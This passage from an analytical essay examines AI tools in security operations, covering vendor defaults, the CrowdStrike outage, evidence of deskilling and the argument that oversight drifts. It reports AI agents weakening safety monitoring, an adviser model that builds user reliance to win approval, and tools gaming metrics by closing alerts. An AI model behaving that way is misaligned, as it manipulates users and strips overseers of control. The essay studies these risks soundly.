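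Defaults also affect what analysts see. In February 2026, Microsoft published six rules for filtering out low-priority alerts, gave administrators ten days to inspect them, and then activated them for everyone who had not opted out (Microsoft, 2026). Security Copilot, the company's AI assistant for security staff, has grown in a similar way. Microsoft (2026) describes a move from automated summaries to agents that investigate incidents and run workflows. Microsoft's *Notice* stated that customers with its E5 subscription would get the assistant between April and June 2026, with no action required. Those customers may not use the assistant, but they no longer have to decide whether to buy it.

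Microsoft (2026) says it wants a SOC that runs at machine speed "while keeping humans firmly in control". Most customers keep formal authority because they can change the settings, but small companies that use Defender for Business can't change the automation level. Microsoft advises other customers against turning automation off, and Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* reports similar advice against excluding machines from automatic disruption. The share of customers who have ever changed a default would measure their control better than the existence of the setting does.

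People at Microsoft chose each of these changes and gave reasons, some of them good, so the changes aren't drift on the company's part. They can still be drift for a customer, because the tool's authority grew without anyone there deciding that it should. Ghanem reserves such decisions for an accountable person, but under an opt-out default, that person's silence counts as a decision. A customer could check for this drift by listing every new power its tools gained in the past year and asking who agreed to each.

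Other companies are moving the same way. *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (SecurityInfoWatch, July 2026) reports the launch of an agent that contains threats to user accounts by itself. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) describes a survey in which 39% of respondents had AI in full production and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. The survey came from Dropzone AI, which sells such a product.

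Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* reports on a SANS Institute survey of 536 people, 78% of whom actively used AI in their security work in 2026, up from half in 2025. Over the same period, the share reporting significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats rose to 63%. Two-thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said it had done so more than 20 times. Practitioners were comfortable letting AI classify threats, but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack was real.

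People who notice that a tool has misled them are evidently still checking some of its work, which is evidence against the strongest form of the drift objection. But companies have kept adopting the tools despite the complaints, either because the tools are worth having even with their faults or because companies feel they can't do without them.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that runs on customers' computers. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe every program that starts and block malicious ones. A fault there can crash the whole computer.

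CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, and customers could keep some or all of their machines one or two versions behind. The second kind, Rapid Response Content, was data about new attack behaviour for the sensor to look for. Attackers change their methods quickly, so CrowdStrike delivered this data straight from the cloud, and customers' staging rules did not apply to it.

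The mistake dated from February 2024, when, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), engineers defined a new type of detection rule with 21 input fields but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The test rules, and the first ones that customers received, accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in that field. An automatic checker passed this rule because it expected the sensor to supply 21 values. The sensor then tried to read a value beyond the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

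CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the machines that had already crashed. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put their number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Although the share was small, the disruption was widespread because many of the affected companies ran critical services. Microsoft assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers restore services.

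Customers who had stayed a version or two behind as a precaution were not protected if their version was 7.11 or later, because the precaution limited only one route into their machines and the faulty file arrived by another. CrowdStrike also misplaced its trust when it released the rules based on a stress test in March, its confidence in the checker, and the success of earlier rules. An analyst who stops reading a tool's verdicts after a run of good ones is reasoning in much the same way.

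No AI system chose to do any of this. The fault was in one of the rules that CrowdStrike's engineers write, which the company distinguishes from the AI models that the sensor also contains. Customers still depended on the product. Ten days later, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again, so few customers can have removed it. Some may have judged that it still prevented more harm than it had caused, and others may have been unable to replace it in ten days.

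CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs, made the sensor check the length of the list before reading from it, and added tests with specific values in every field. It also began to release rapid content in stages and let customers decide where and when to install it. If the first stage covers 1% of machines and the company notices the fault before the second, an error like this one would crash about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. The other 99% wait longer for protection against a new attack, so a customer who delays updates reduces the risk of a crash but stays exposed to new attacks for longer.

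The failure led to better control over what enters the kernel, the most privileged part of a customer's machine, but it did not reduce the CrowdStrike sensor's access to the kernel. The company wrote in August 2024 that significant work remained before a robust security product could run on Windows without a kernel driver.

### Whether overseeing a tool erodes skill

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. As machines take over more of the work, operators lose their skill and their sense of what is going on, but they still have to handle the cases the machine can't, which need the most skill.

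*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". An analyst who investigates 20 alerts a day by hand keeps learning what normal traffic looks like. One who approves 100 finished reports from an AI tool gets less of that practice, and someone hired after the tool was introduced may never have had any.

Training can create a feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve quickly and accept any fluent explanation. If the developer trains the model on approvals as a measure of success, the model learns to produce confident summaries and simple, skimmable plans. Reviewers then find mistakes harder to notice, and their approvals become an even weaker sign of good work in the next round of training. For example, if reviewers approve 98% of short, confident reports and 90% of longer ones that admit doubt, training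 favours the short reports even when the longer ones are more often right.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present this loop as a possibility. It can occur only if a developer trains on approvals without checking them, and checking a sample against independent judgements would weaken it. They also suggest tracking whether an agent's reports become more confident as its reviewers tire, and whether reviewers still ask for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may be tempted to use it for performance reviews.

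One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine only returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while a long plan is under way, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference is real, but some of the evidence cited for mental decline comes from tasks such as writing essays with a chatbot, and we can infer little from them about how fast an experienced overseer would lose skill.

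Medicine has more direct measurements. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using an AI tool to spot growths in late 2021. After that, examinations were done with or without the tool depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations, when the doctors were still getting used to the tool.

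The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before the tool was introduced and 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The two groups of patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment missed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may also have been busier. The fall was larger at the two centres with the highest initial rates, and the researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Zhou (2025), in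 *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study doesn't report how long the doctors spent looking, and that it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI had been assigned to that group at random.

The adenoma detection rate was 25.3% even with the tool, lower than the 28.4% doctors achieved before they had it, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. Doctors may have lost skill that the tool only partly made up for. Alternatively, later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rate with or without the tool.

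*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients in the first phase and 27.2% in the last, while the rates for the seven less experienced doctors were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the experienced doctors still allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

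Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days, and suggest that their loss of skill may fade once the tool is gone. That would be more reassuring for a hospital that gives up its AI than for an SOC, where a team whose tool fails during an attack needs its skill the same day.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, is more hopeful, citing work by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection held up over three years. But doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. These studies make skill loss a reasonable worry, but its size is uncertain.

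The security surveys measure use and trust, so they can't show whether analysts are losing skill. An SOC could test this by copying the Norwegian design and having analysts investigate recorded incidents by hand before they get the tool, after a year with it, and again after a month without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%, the SOC would need about 290 planted attacks at each stage, so it would have to pool its analysts' results.

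### What holds the bounds in place

Permissions are most secure when software outside the model enforces them. If the tool's account has no right to wipe a machine, a request to wipe one fails, however the model has interpreted its instructions. Instructions alone limit the tool less reliably. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. External enforcement is the best supported of the measures here because the case for it rests mostly on how access control works and depends little on psychology.

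External enforcement can still fail. CrowdStrike's checker was separate from the file it checked, but it shared the false assumption about the 21st value. Someone therefore has to test the enforcement on the real system with requests it should refuse. External enforcement also doesn't stop people from granting more permissions, and dependence puts pressure on those same people.

Expiry dates help keep a service bounded, because a power ends unless somebody renews it. Microsoft's vulnerability shields retire automatically once the patch is in place. However, customers can also use shields for in-house applications and old software, and a program that nobody maintains may never get a patch. A shield also makes patching less urgent. In Microsoft's data, 38% of critical exposures from its monthly updates were still unpatched after five days. A fixed expiry date would at least force a review,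 but a company with 200 shields on monthly renewal would face about ten decisions every working day, and staff could easily start renewing them by reflex. There is good evidence that expiry dates can be enforced, but little evidence that people renew wisely. A team could test this by planting a few renewal requests that should be refused.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend rotating staff between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI. The Polish centres did something close to this, using the tool on some dates and not others. The doctors did 47% of their later examinations without it, far more unaided practice than most companies would pay for, and their detection rate still fell. Either the tool caused the fall and this much rotation didn't prevent it, or something else caused it and the study provides no evidence that rotation was needed. There is somewhat better support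 for rotating staff to keep them alert. Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, though this doesn't show how much a break would help.

The same doubt applies to using drills without the tool to preserve skill. But after a drill with planted attacks, analysts can learn what they missed, while a doctor doing an ordinary colonoscopy doesn't learn of an adenoma nobody saw. This feedback might make drills more effective than routine unaided work.

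Drills are useful even if they preserve no skill, because they measure dependence. Suppose a team catches 85% of planted attacks with its tool and 40% without it. The company can still switch the tool off, but its team would then catch less than half as many attacks. Managers can use that result to decide whether to hire more analysts, pay for a second tool that doesn't fail in the same way, or accept the risk, and they should do so before a faulty update disables the tool.

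## Whether drift turns bounded services into an agent

A company that knows how badly it would cope without its tool can still decide to do something about it. If the drift objection is right, such decisions eventually stop making a difference. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Under pressure, people's approval stops distinguishing good proposals from bad ones.
2. Where the tools also assemble the evidence and propose the actions, their objectives steer outcomes more than the overseers' wishes do.
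3. A system steered in this way is goal-directed.
4. Dependence removes the means of taking direction back.

The conclusion is that a defence made of bounded services ends up as an agent that nobody built. For the conclusion to follow, all four premises have to hold for the same operation at the same time. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 41%. But the premises can be partly true, and weaker versions could support a weaker conclusion that is still worrying.

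### Whether approval stops discriminating

The word "stops" is too strong for the evidence. Human reviewers caught between 14% and 76% of planted bad proposals, and they caught the most when the prompt showed them more of the relevant facts. A defender of Drexler's scheme can say that poor approval is a design fault that companies can fix with better prompts, shorter queues and regular tests.

Companies also have a reason to drop human review. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one step helps only in proportion to that step's share of the total time. Suppose a tool takes one minute to prepare a response and an analyst takes nine minutes to review it. An infinitely fast tool would shorten the process from ten minutes to nine, while removing the analyst would shorten it to one. As tools get faster, review accounts for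 a larger share of the delay, so the case for dropping it grows even if the reviewers are as good as ever.

Gwern gives the example of advanced chess, in which a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, the human players mostly picked from moves the program suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

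Because every game has a result, chess players could find out that their choices were hurting the team. An SOC rarely learns about the attacks it missed, so it could go years without knowing that it had dropped a useful reviewer or kept a useless one. The safer claim is therefore that reviewers with heavy workloads miss many bad proposals, and that their employers have a growing reason to tolerate this.

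The chess program also had the same objective as its human partner, to win, so the team's goal didn't change when the program took over choosing the moves. Handing decisions to a tool changes the direction of a defence only if the tool's objective differs from what the people want.

### Whether the tools' objectives replace people's wishes

One objection is that the tools' objectives are the people's wishes, written down in advance. Tom Davidson (2025), in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI is well aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people want, and could even increase people's effective control, since people are often selfish and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly describes how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. If a retailer's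 tool handles every intrusion as the executives would have wished, the retailer has lost nothing important by not choosing the responses itself.

This is a good objection, but it assumes that developers can turn the executives' wishes into an objective. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly than goals they can't. For example, law enforcement that reduces complaints and makes people report feeling safer might eventually do so by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints.

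A company's security is hard to measure for the same reason. The company wants fewer successful attacks, but it can count only the ones it discovers. If engineers reward a tool for a low count, the tool can score well by preventing attacks or by closing the alerts that would have revealed them. Christiano expects people to overcome such problems for a while by improving the measures, until the systems become too complex for people to manage. A security team can improve its measure by planting attacks, because it knows how many it planted.

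Approval is also easy to measure, and a tool that developers reward for it could gain control even if it can only give advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this with a number ε, the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. When ε is 0, the advice has no effect. When it is 1, the adviser is in effect an agent acting through the person. Influence changes from one round of advice to the next:

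next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how much a message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. In each round, the adviser can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a slightly less helpful one that builds some. The less helpful answer earns less approval now, but people who rely on an adviser question it less and rate its later answers more highly.

In Oberman's example, a reliance-building message loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval and raises its influence from 0 to 0.01. The added influence gains 0.01 units in every later round, with each round counting for 5% less than the one before, and reliance never fades. A message in the first round gains back 0.097 units in a 15-round session, which is less than the 0.1 lost, but 0.102 units in a 16-round session. If the relationship has no limit on its length, the adviser's best policy is to send 64 such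 messages, until the person follows about 47% of its advice, and then give only the most helpful answers.

A safety check on individual messages would miss this growing reliance, because a message can add to it while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway. Oberman finds that a fixed limit on influence caps part of the loss, and that wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, but neither remedy undoes the steering that has already happened.

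The model leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan, as a good analyst often does. It also assumes that the adviser maximises approval over a long relationship, but developers can choose a different objective. Drexler proposes optimising advice for the results it would have if the client followed it, so the adviser has no reason to influence whether the client follows it. He grants that competition may still favour systems that produce "perversely appealing" messages. A vendor whose customers renew because they like the tool's reports faces this pressure.

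A tool that assembles the evidence and proposes the actions can steer decisions, but its objective may still be a good one. How far the tools' objectives replace people's wishes therefore depends on what the developers reward and on whether anyone keeps comparing those rewards with what the company wants.

### Whether services can add up to an agent

Drexler argues most extensively against the step from a steered system to a goal-directed one. He calls the case for treating any system of rational AI agents as a single agent "extraordinarily weak". Part of that case rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that anyone whose choices meet certain standards of consistency acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. But even a system that never acts meets those standards, and so does one that acts only once, because it has no other choices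 to be inconsistent with. A service can therefore be perfectly rational without pursuing anything beyond its current task.

Even if every service maximises something, the system as a whole does not have to. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and rational agents who interact can end up with an outcome that all of them like less than another possible one. Drexler also points out that a client can talk to one service or to its competitor, which would be impossible if they were a single agent.

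Suppose a retailer has one tool that its engineers reward for stopping intrusions and another that they reward for keeping servers online. The first isolates a server and the second reconnects it. If this happens five times in a night, the intrusion isn't contained and the shop doesn't stay online. Drift could therefore leave the retailer with tools that work against each other rather than an agent.

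However, a system can be goal-directed without maximising anything. Kenton and colleagues' definition requires only that it adapt when its actions have different effects. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) turns that definition into three conditions. The system must generate actions towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. Miehling and colleagues argue that simple agents, people and their environment can together meet these conditions to a higher degree than any of the agents does alone.

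*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares this to a termite colony. People can predict the colony's behaviour well by assuming that it aims to build a mound, even though it would be odd to say that any one termite has this aim. The report applies the idea to Drexler's services. Separate tools for planning research, predicting the properties of molecules and synthesising chemicals might together design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. The report describes such claims about advanced AI as speculative, because emergent behaviour is hard to identify.

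A defensive version might involve three tools, which rank alerts, isolate servers and suspend user accounts. An intruder finds a second route to the customer data, so isolating servers no longer protects it. As the alerts continue, the ranking tool moves them up the list, which prompts the account tool to suspend the stolen account. The data is safe again, although engineers gave none of the tools the aim of protecting it. If the staff did nothing in the meantime, the three tools together adapted as an agent would, but if an engineer rewired them, the adaptation came from the engineer.

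Drexler accepts that coupled services might become agent-like in risky ways, and writes that the unintended emergence of problematic agent behaviour "must be a real concern". He sees "no bright line" between agents and non-agents. To avoid the risk, he wants research on how to design stable and transparent combinations of services, and on how a system with emergent agent-like behaviour would act. He therefore disagrees with the drift argument mostly about how likely this outcome is, which researchers haven't measured.

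In 2026 Drexler described a possible safeguard in which institutions divide planning, choice and execution, so a planning system can't act until somebody else has chosen its plan. But drift weakens the choice in particular. If the chooser approves whatever the planner proposes, the planner is in effect choosing too, even if the roles are formally separate. The safeguard would work better with two competing planners, because the chooser would at least have to notice how their plans differ.

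Even if the three tools together form an agent, it may be a fairly modest one. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy in means, the freedom to find ways to reach a given goal, from autonomy in ends, the freedom to set the goal. The tools have only autonomy in means. They protect data, as people wanted, and are far from the superintelligence Bostrom warned about.

Two arguments suggest that something worse could develop. *Tools want to become agents* describes a user asking a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the resources the user controls. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act, though the user would still have to accept that plan. Christiano worries that training could produce systems that seek influence for its own sake, since behaving well in training is a good way to gain influence. Suppressing such systems requires understanding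 more than they do. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, the suppression has to be automated too, and the automated defenders could start seeking influence for the same reason.

That would be a serious problem for Drexler, because his defensive services are automated defenders of this kind. But Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Aims that arise in training are also a separate danger from drift, since they could appear in a tool even if its overseers read every proposal.

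Gwern argues that people will build agents on purpose, which is a simpler route than drift. An AI system that chooses its own actions can decide which data to examine and how long to think about it, so it should be better at finding answers. In an SOC, an investigator that picks its next search will probably outperform a classifier that sees only what the detection rule collected. If companies buy agents for this reason, the drift argument's claim that nobody built them will be wrong.

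### Whether people can take direction back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the permanent loss of human influence from dependence and temporary delegation, neither of which it treats as enough. Davidson argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, perhaps with help from AI, whereas a sudden takeover may not. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises theories of gradual decline for including only feedback that makes matters worse and leaving out conflict and organised resistance, which have often changed the course of a technology.

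Two defensive cases support these critics. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force took back the decision to fire, and after the 2024 crash, CrowdStrike gave its customers control over its rapid updates. But both failures were obvious, and a tool that closes the wrong alerts without anyone noticing may never lead people to take back control in the same way.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known case for pessimism, argues that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labor. If AI does the work, that need disappears, and votes and purchases also lose much of their force. Companies and states that keep people involved fall behind those that don't. Economic power then brings political and cultural influence, which makes the change harder to resist. All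 of this can happen without any AI system seeking power.

The same thing can happen on a small scale in an SOC. Analysts who investigate can refuse an order they think is wrong, and the company has to take them seriously because it can't manage without them. They have much less leverage if they only approve a tool's reports.

For a single company, though, dependence makes taking direction back more expensive but not impossible. A company that needs five extra analysts to manage without its tool can probably find them. If 10,000 such companies have to hire in the same month because of a fault in a popular tool, they need 50,000 analysts between them, and many of those people may never have been trained. Kulveit and colleagues call the cause anticipatory disinvestment, in which people and firms stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace.

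It is also hard to keep people in charge when opponents don't. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that each nation might insist that its adversaries keep human control of their military systems. States could conceivably agree to that, but ransomware gangs won't, so a company that slows its defences to keep human control has to accept the extra losses.

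### When the vendor directs

Even if a company's staff no longer direct its defensive work, other people may now direct it. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small number of people with most of the power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. In computer security, power would go to the people at the vendor who set the defaults.

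Suppose 100 companies use the same product and 80 have never changed its response setting. If the vendor changes the default from "isolate" to "alert only", the response changes at all 80. No executive at any one of these companies could change the response at so many. Microsoft's opt-out changes to Defender work the same way.

The vendor's power has limits. The vendor decides what kind of response customers get, but usually not what happens to a particular server on a particular night. Customers can also complain or leave, although they are less likely to leave if they depend on the product, as CrowdStrike's customers showed.

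If the vendor directs the defence, the drift argument's conclusion is wrong, because people are still choosing the aims. This is only partly reassuring. Drexler wanted people to make the strategic choices, but the vendor's staff may know little about the hospital or shop they are protecting and may not have to answer for the damage. Direction can also drift to AI tools within the vendor. If they write its detection rules and recommend its defaults, somebody should test whether its engineers still reject bad proposals.

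### When nobody directs

Alternatively, a defence may keep running on old settings. Christiano imagines leaders who are nominally in charge but find that they don't control their institutions. Military commanders issue an order, nothing happens, and their attempt to deal with this fails for the same reason. In his story, influence-seeking AI is responsible, but an order can also have no effect because the people who knew which settings to change have left.

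An investigator could distinguish these cases by changing one thing at a time and waiting six months:

| What the investigator changes | If the tools direct | If the vendor directs | If the defence runs on inertia |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's priorities | Little changes | Little changes | Little changes |
| The vendor's priorities | Little changes | Responses change | Little changes |
| Whether isolating servers still protects the data | The tools soon try something else | The vendor eventually changes the method | The tools keep isolating servers |

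In all three cases, the customer's staff would see that their new priorities had no effect. They might conclude that the tools had taken over when the real cause was that nobody had updated a setting since 2023.

Inertia is most likely where a defence consists of fixed rules, and becomes less likely as companies replace those rules with tools that plan. It is also easier to discover, because attackers learn how a fixed defence behaves and get around it, and the damage gives people a reason to intervene. A tool that adapts to attackers will keep succeeding by its own measure, so staff have less reason to ask whether that measure is still right.

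### Ministers and their officials

Government ministers have long signed papers that officials drafted and they barely had time to read. People complain about this but don't usually conclude that the civil service has become an agent nobody built. Christiano grants that the early stages of losing control to AI would look much like the ordinary problem of getting subordinates to serve their superiors. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who formally make the decisions but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them, and what the existing law is. Davidson replies that this arrangement sounds good if the AI is well aligned.

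Officials have an incentive that software normally lacks. They know the minister might ask about any paper, and they may lose their jobs if the answer is bad, so they draft with the minister's wishes in mind even if the minister reads only one paper in 50.

Officials also disagree with one another. A minister who doubts one department's advice can ask another, and an official who thinks a policy is dangerous can refuse to carry it out or resign. Kulveit and colleagues consider this ability to refuse an important check on governments. Ten copies of one AI model are a much weaker check, because they are likely to overlook the same things.

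A company can recreate some of these conditions by buying tools from competing developers, questioning a random sample of proposals in depth, and making a named engineer accountable for each tool's objective. An SOC has to set up these arrangements and keep paying for them, whereas a minister inherits similar ones from a long-established civil service.

### Replacing the approver with an automatic signature

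Suppose somebody secretly replaces the company's approver with a program that signs every proposal after a believable delay. Would any outcome change this week, or this year?

Suppose the approver normally reviews 200 proposals a week, two of them harmful, and rejects one of the harmful ones and six of the useful ones. The automatic signature would then change seven outcomes in the first week, because one harmful action and six useful ones that the approver would have blocked would go ahead. If the approver had already been signing everything, no outcomes would change.

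If nothing changed in the first week, that would be weak evidence that the approver is useless. A minister's officials would also go on drafting as usual for a week if a machine secretly signed their papers in the minister's place. The approver's influence may be slower, for example when complaints lead an engineer to lower a default, or when developers use the rejections to retrain the tool. Outcomes would then start to differ after some months. In Oberman's example, the adviser had no incentive to build reliance over 15 rounds but had one over 16, which is another reason to keep watching.

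Conversely, the signature might let the tool wrongly isolate a laptop that the approver would have left online, and a technician might reconnect it the next morning. Outcomes change that week but differ little by the end of the year, because someone else corrects the mistakes. This holds only for mistakes that people can undo.

If nothing changes over the week or the year, the approver makes no difference, but other people in the company still might. To find out, the investigator can leave the automatic signature in place and reverse the executives' priorities, as in the intervention test. If the outcomes follow the new priorities within six months, people are directing the defence through its settings, and the company could drop the approval step without losing control. If the outcomes don't follow, the investigator should look at the vendor, the tools and the age of the settings.

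No responsible company would run the experiment exactly like this, because the bad proposals would be carried out. For the week, it could instead use a copy of the network to run the proposals that the approver rejected. For the year, it would need two comparable teams, one with a real approver and one with the automatic signature, and a separate safeguard against irreversible actions.

The secret would be hard to keep for a year, because a manager would eventually ask the approver why a server went offline. But if a real approver could answer only by forwarding the tool's report, the program could do that too.
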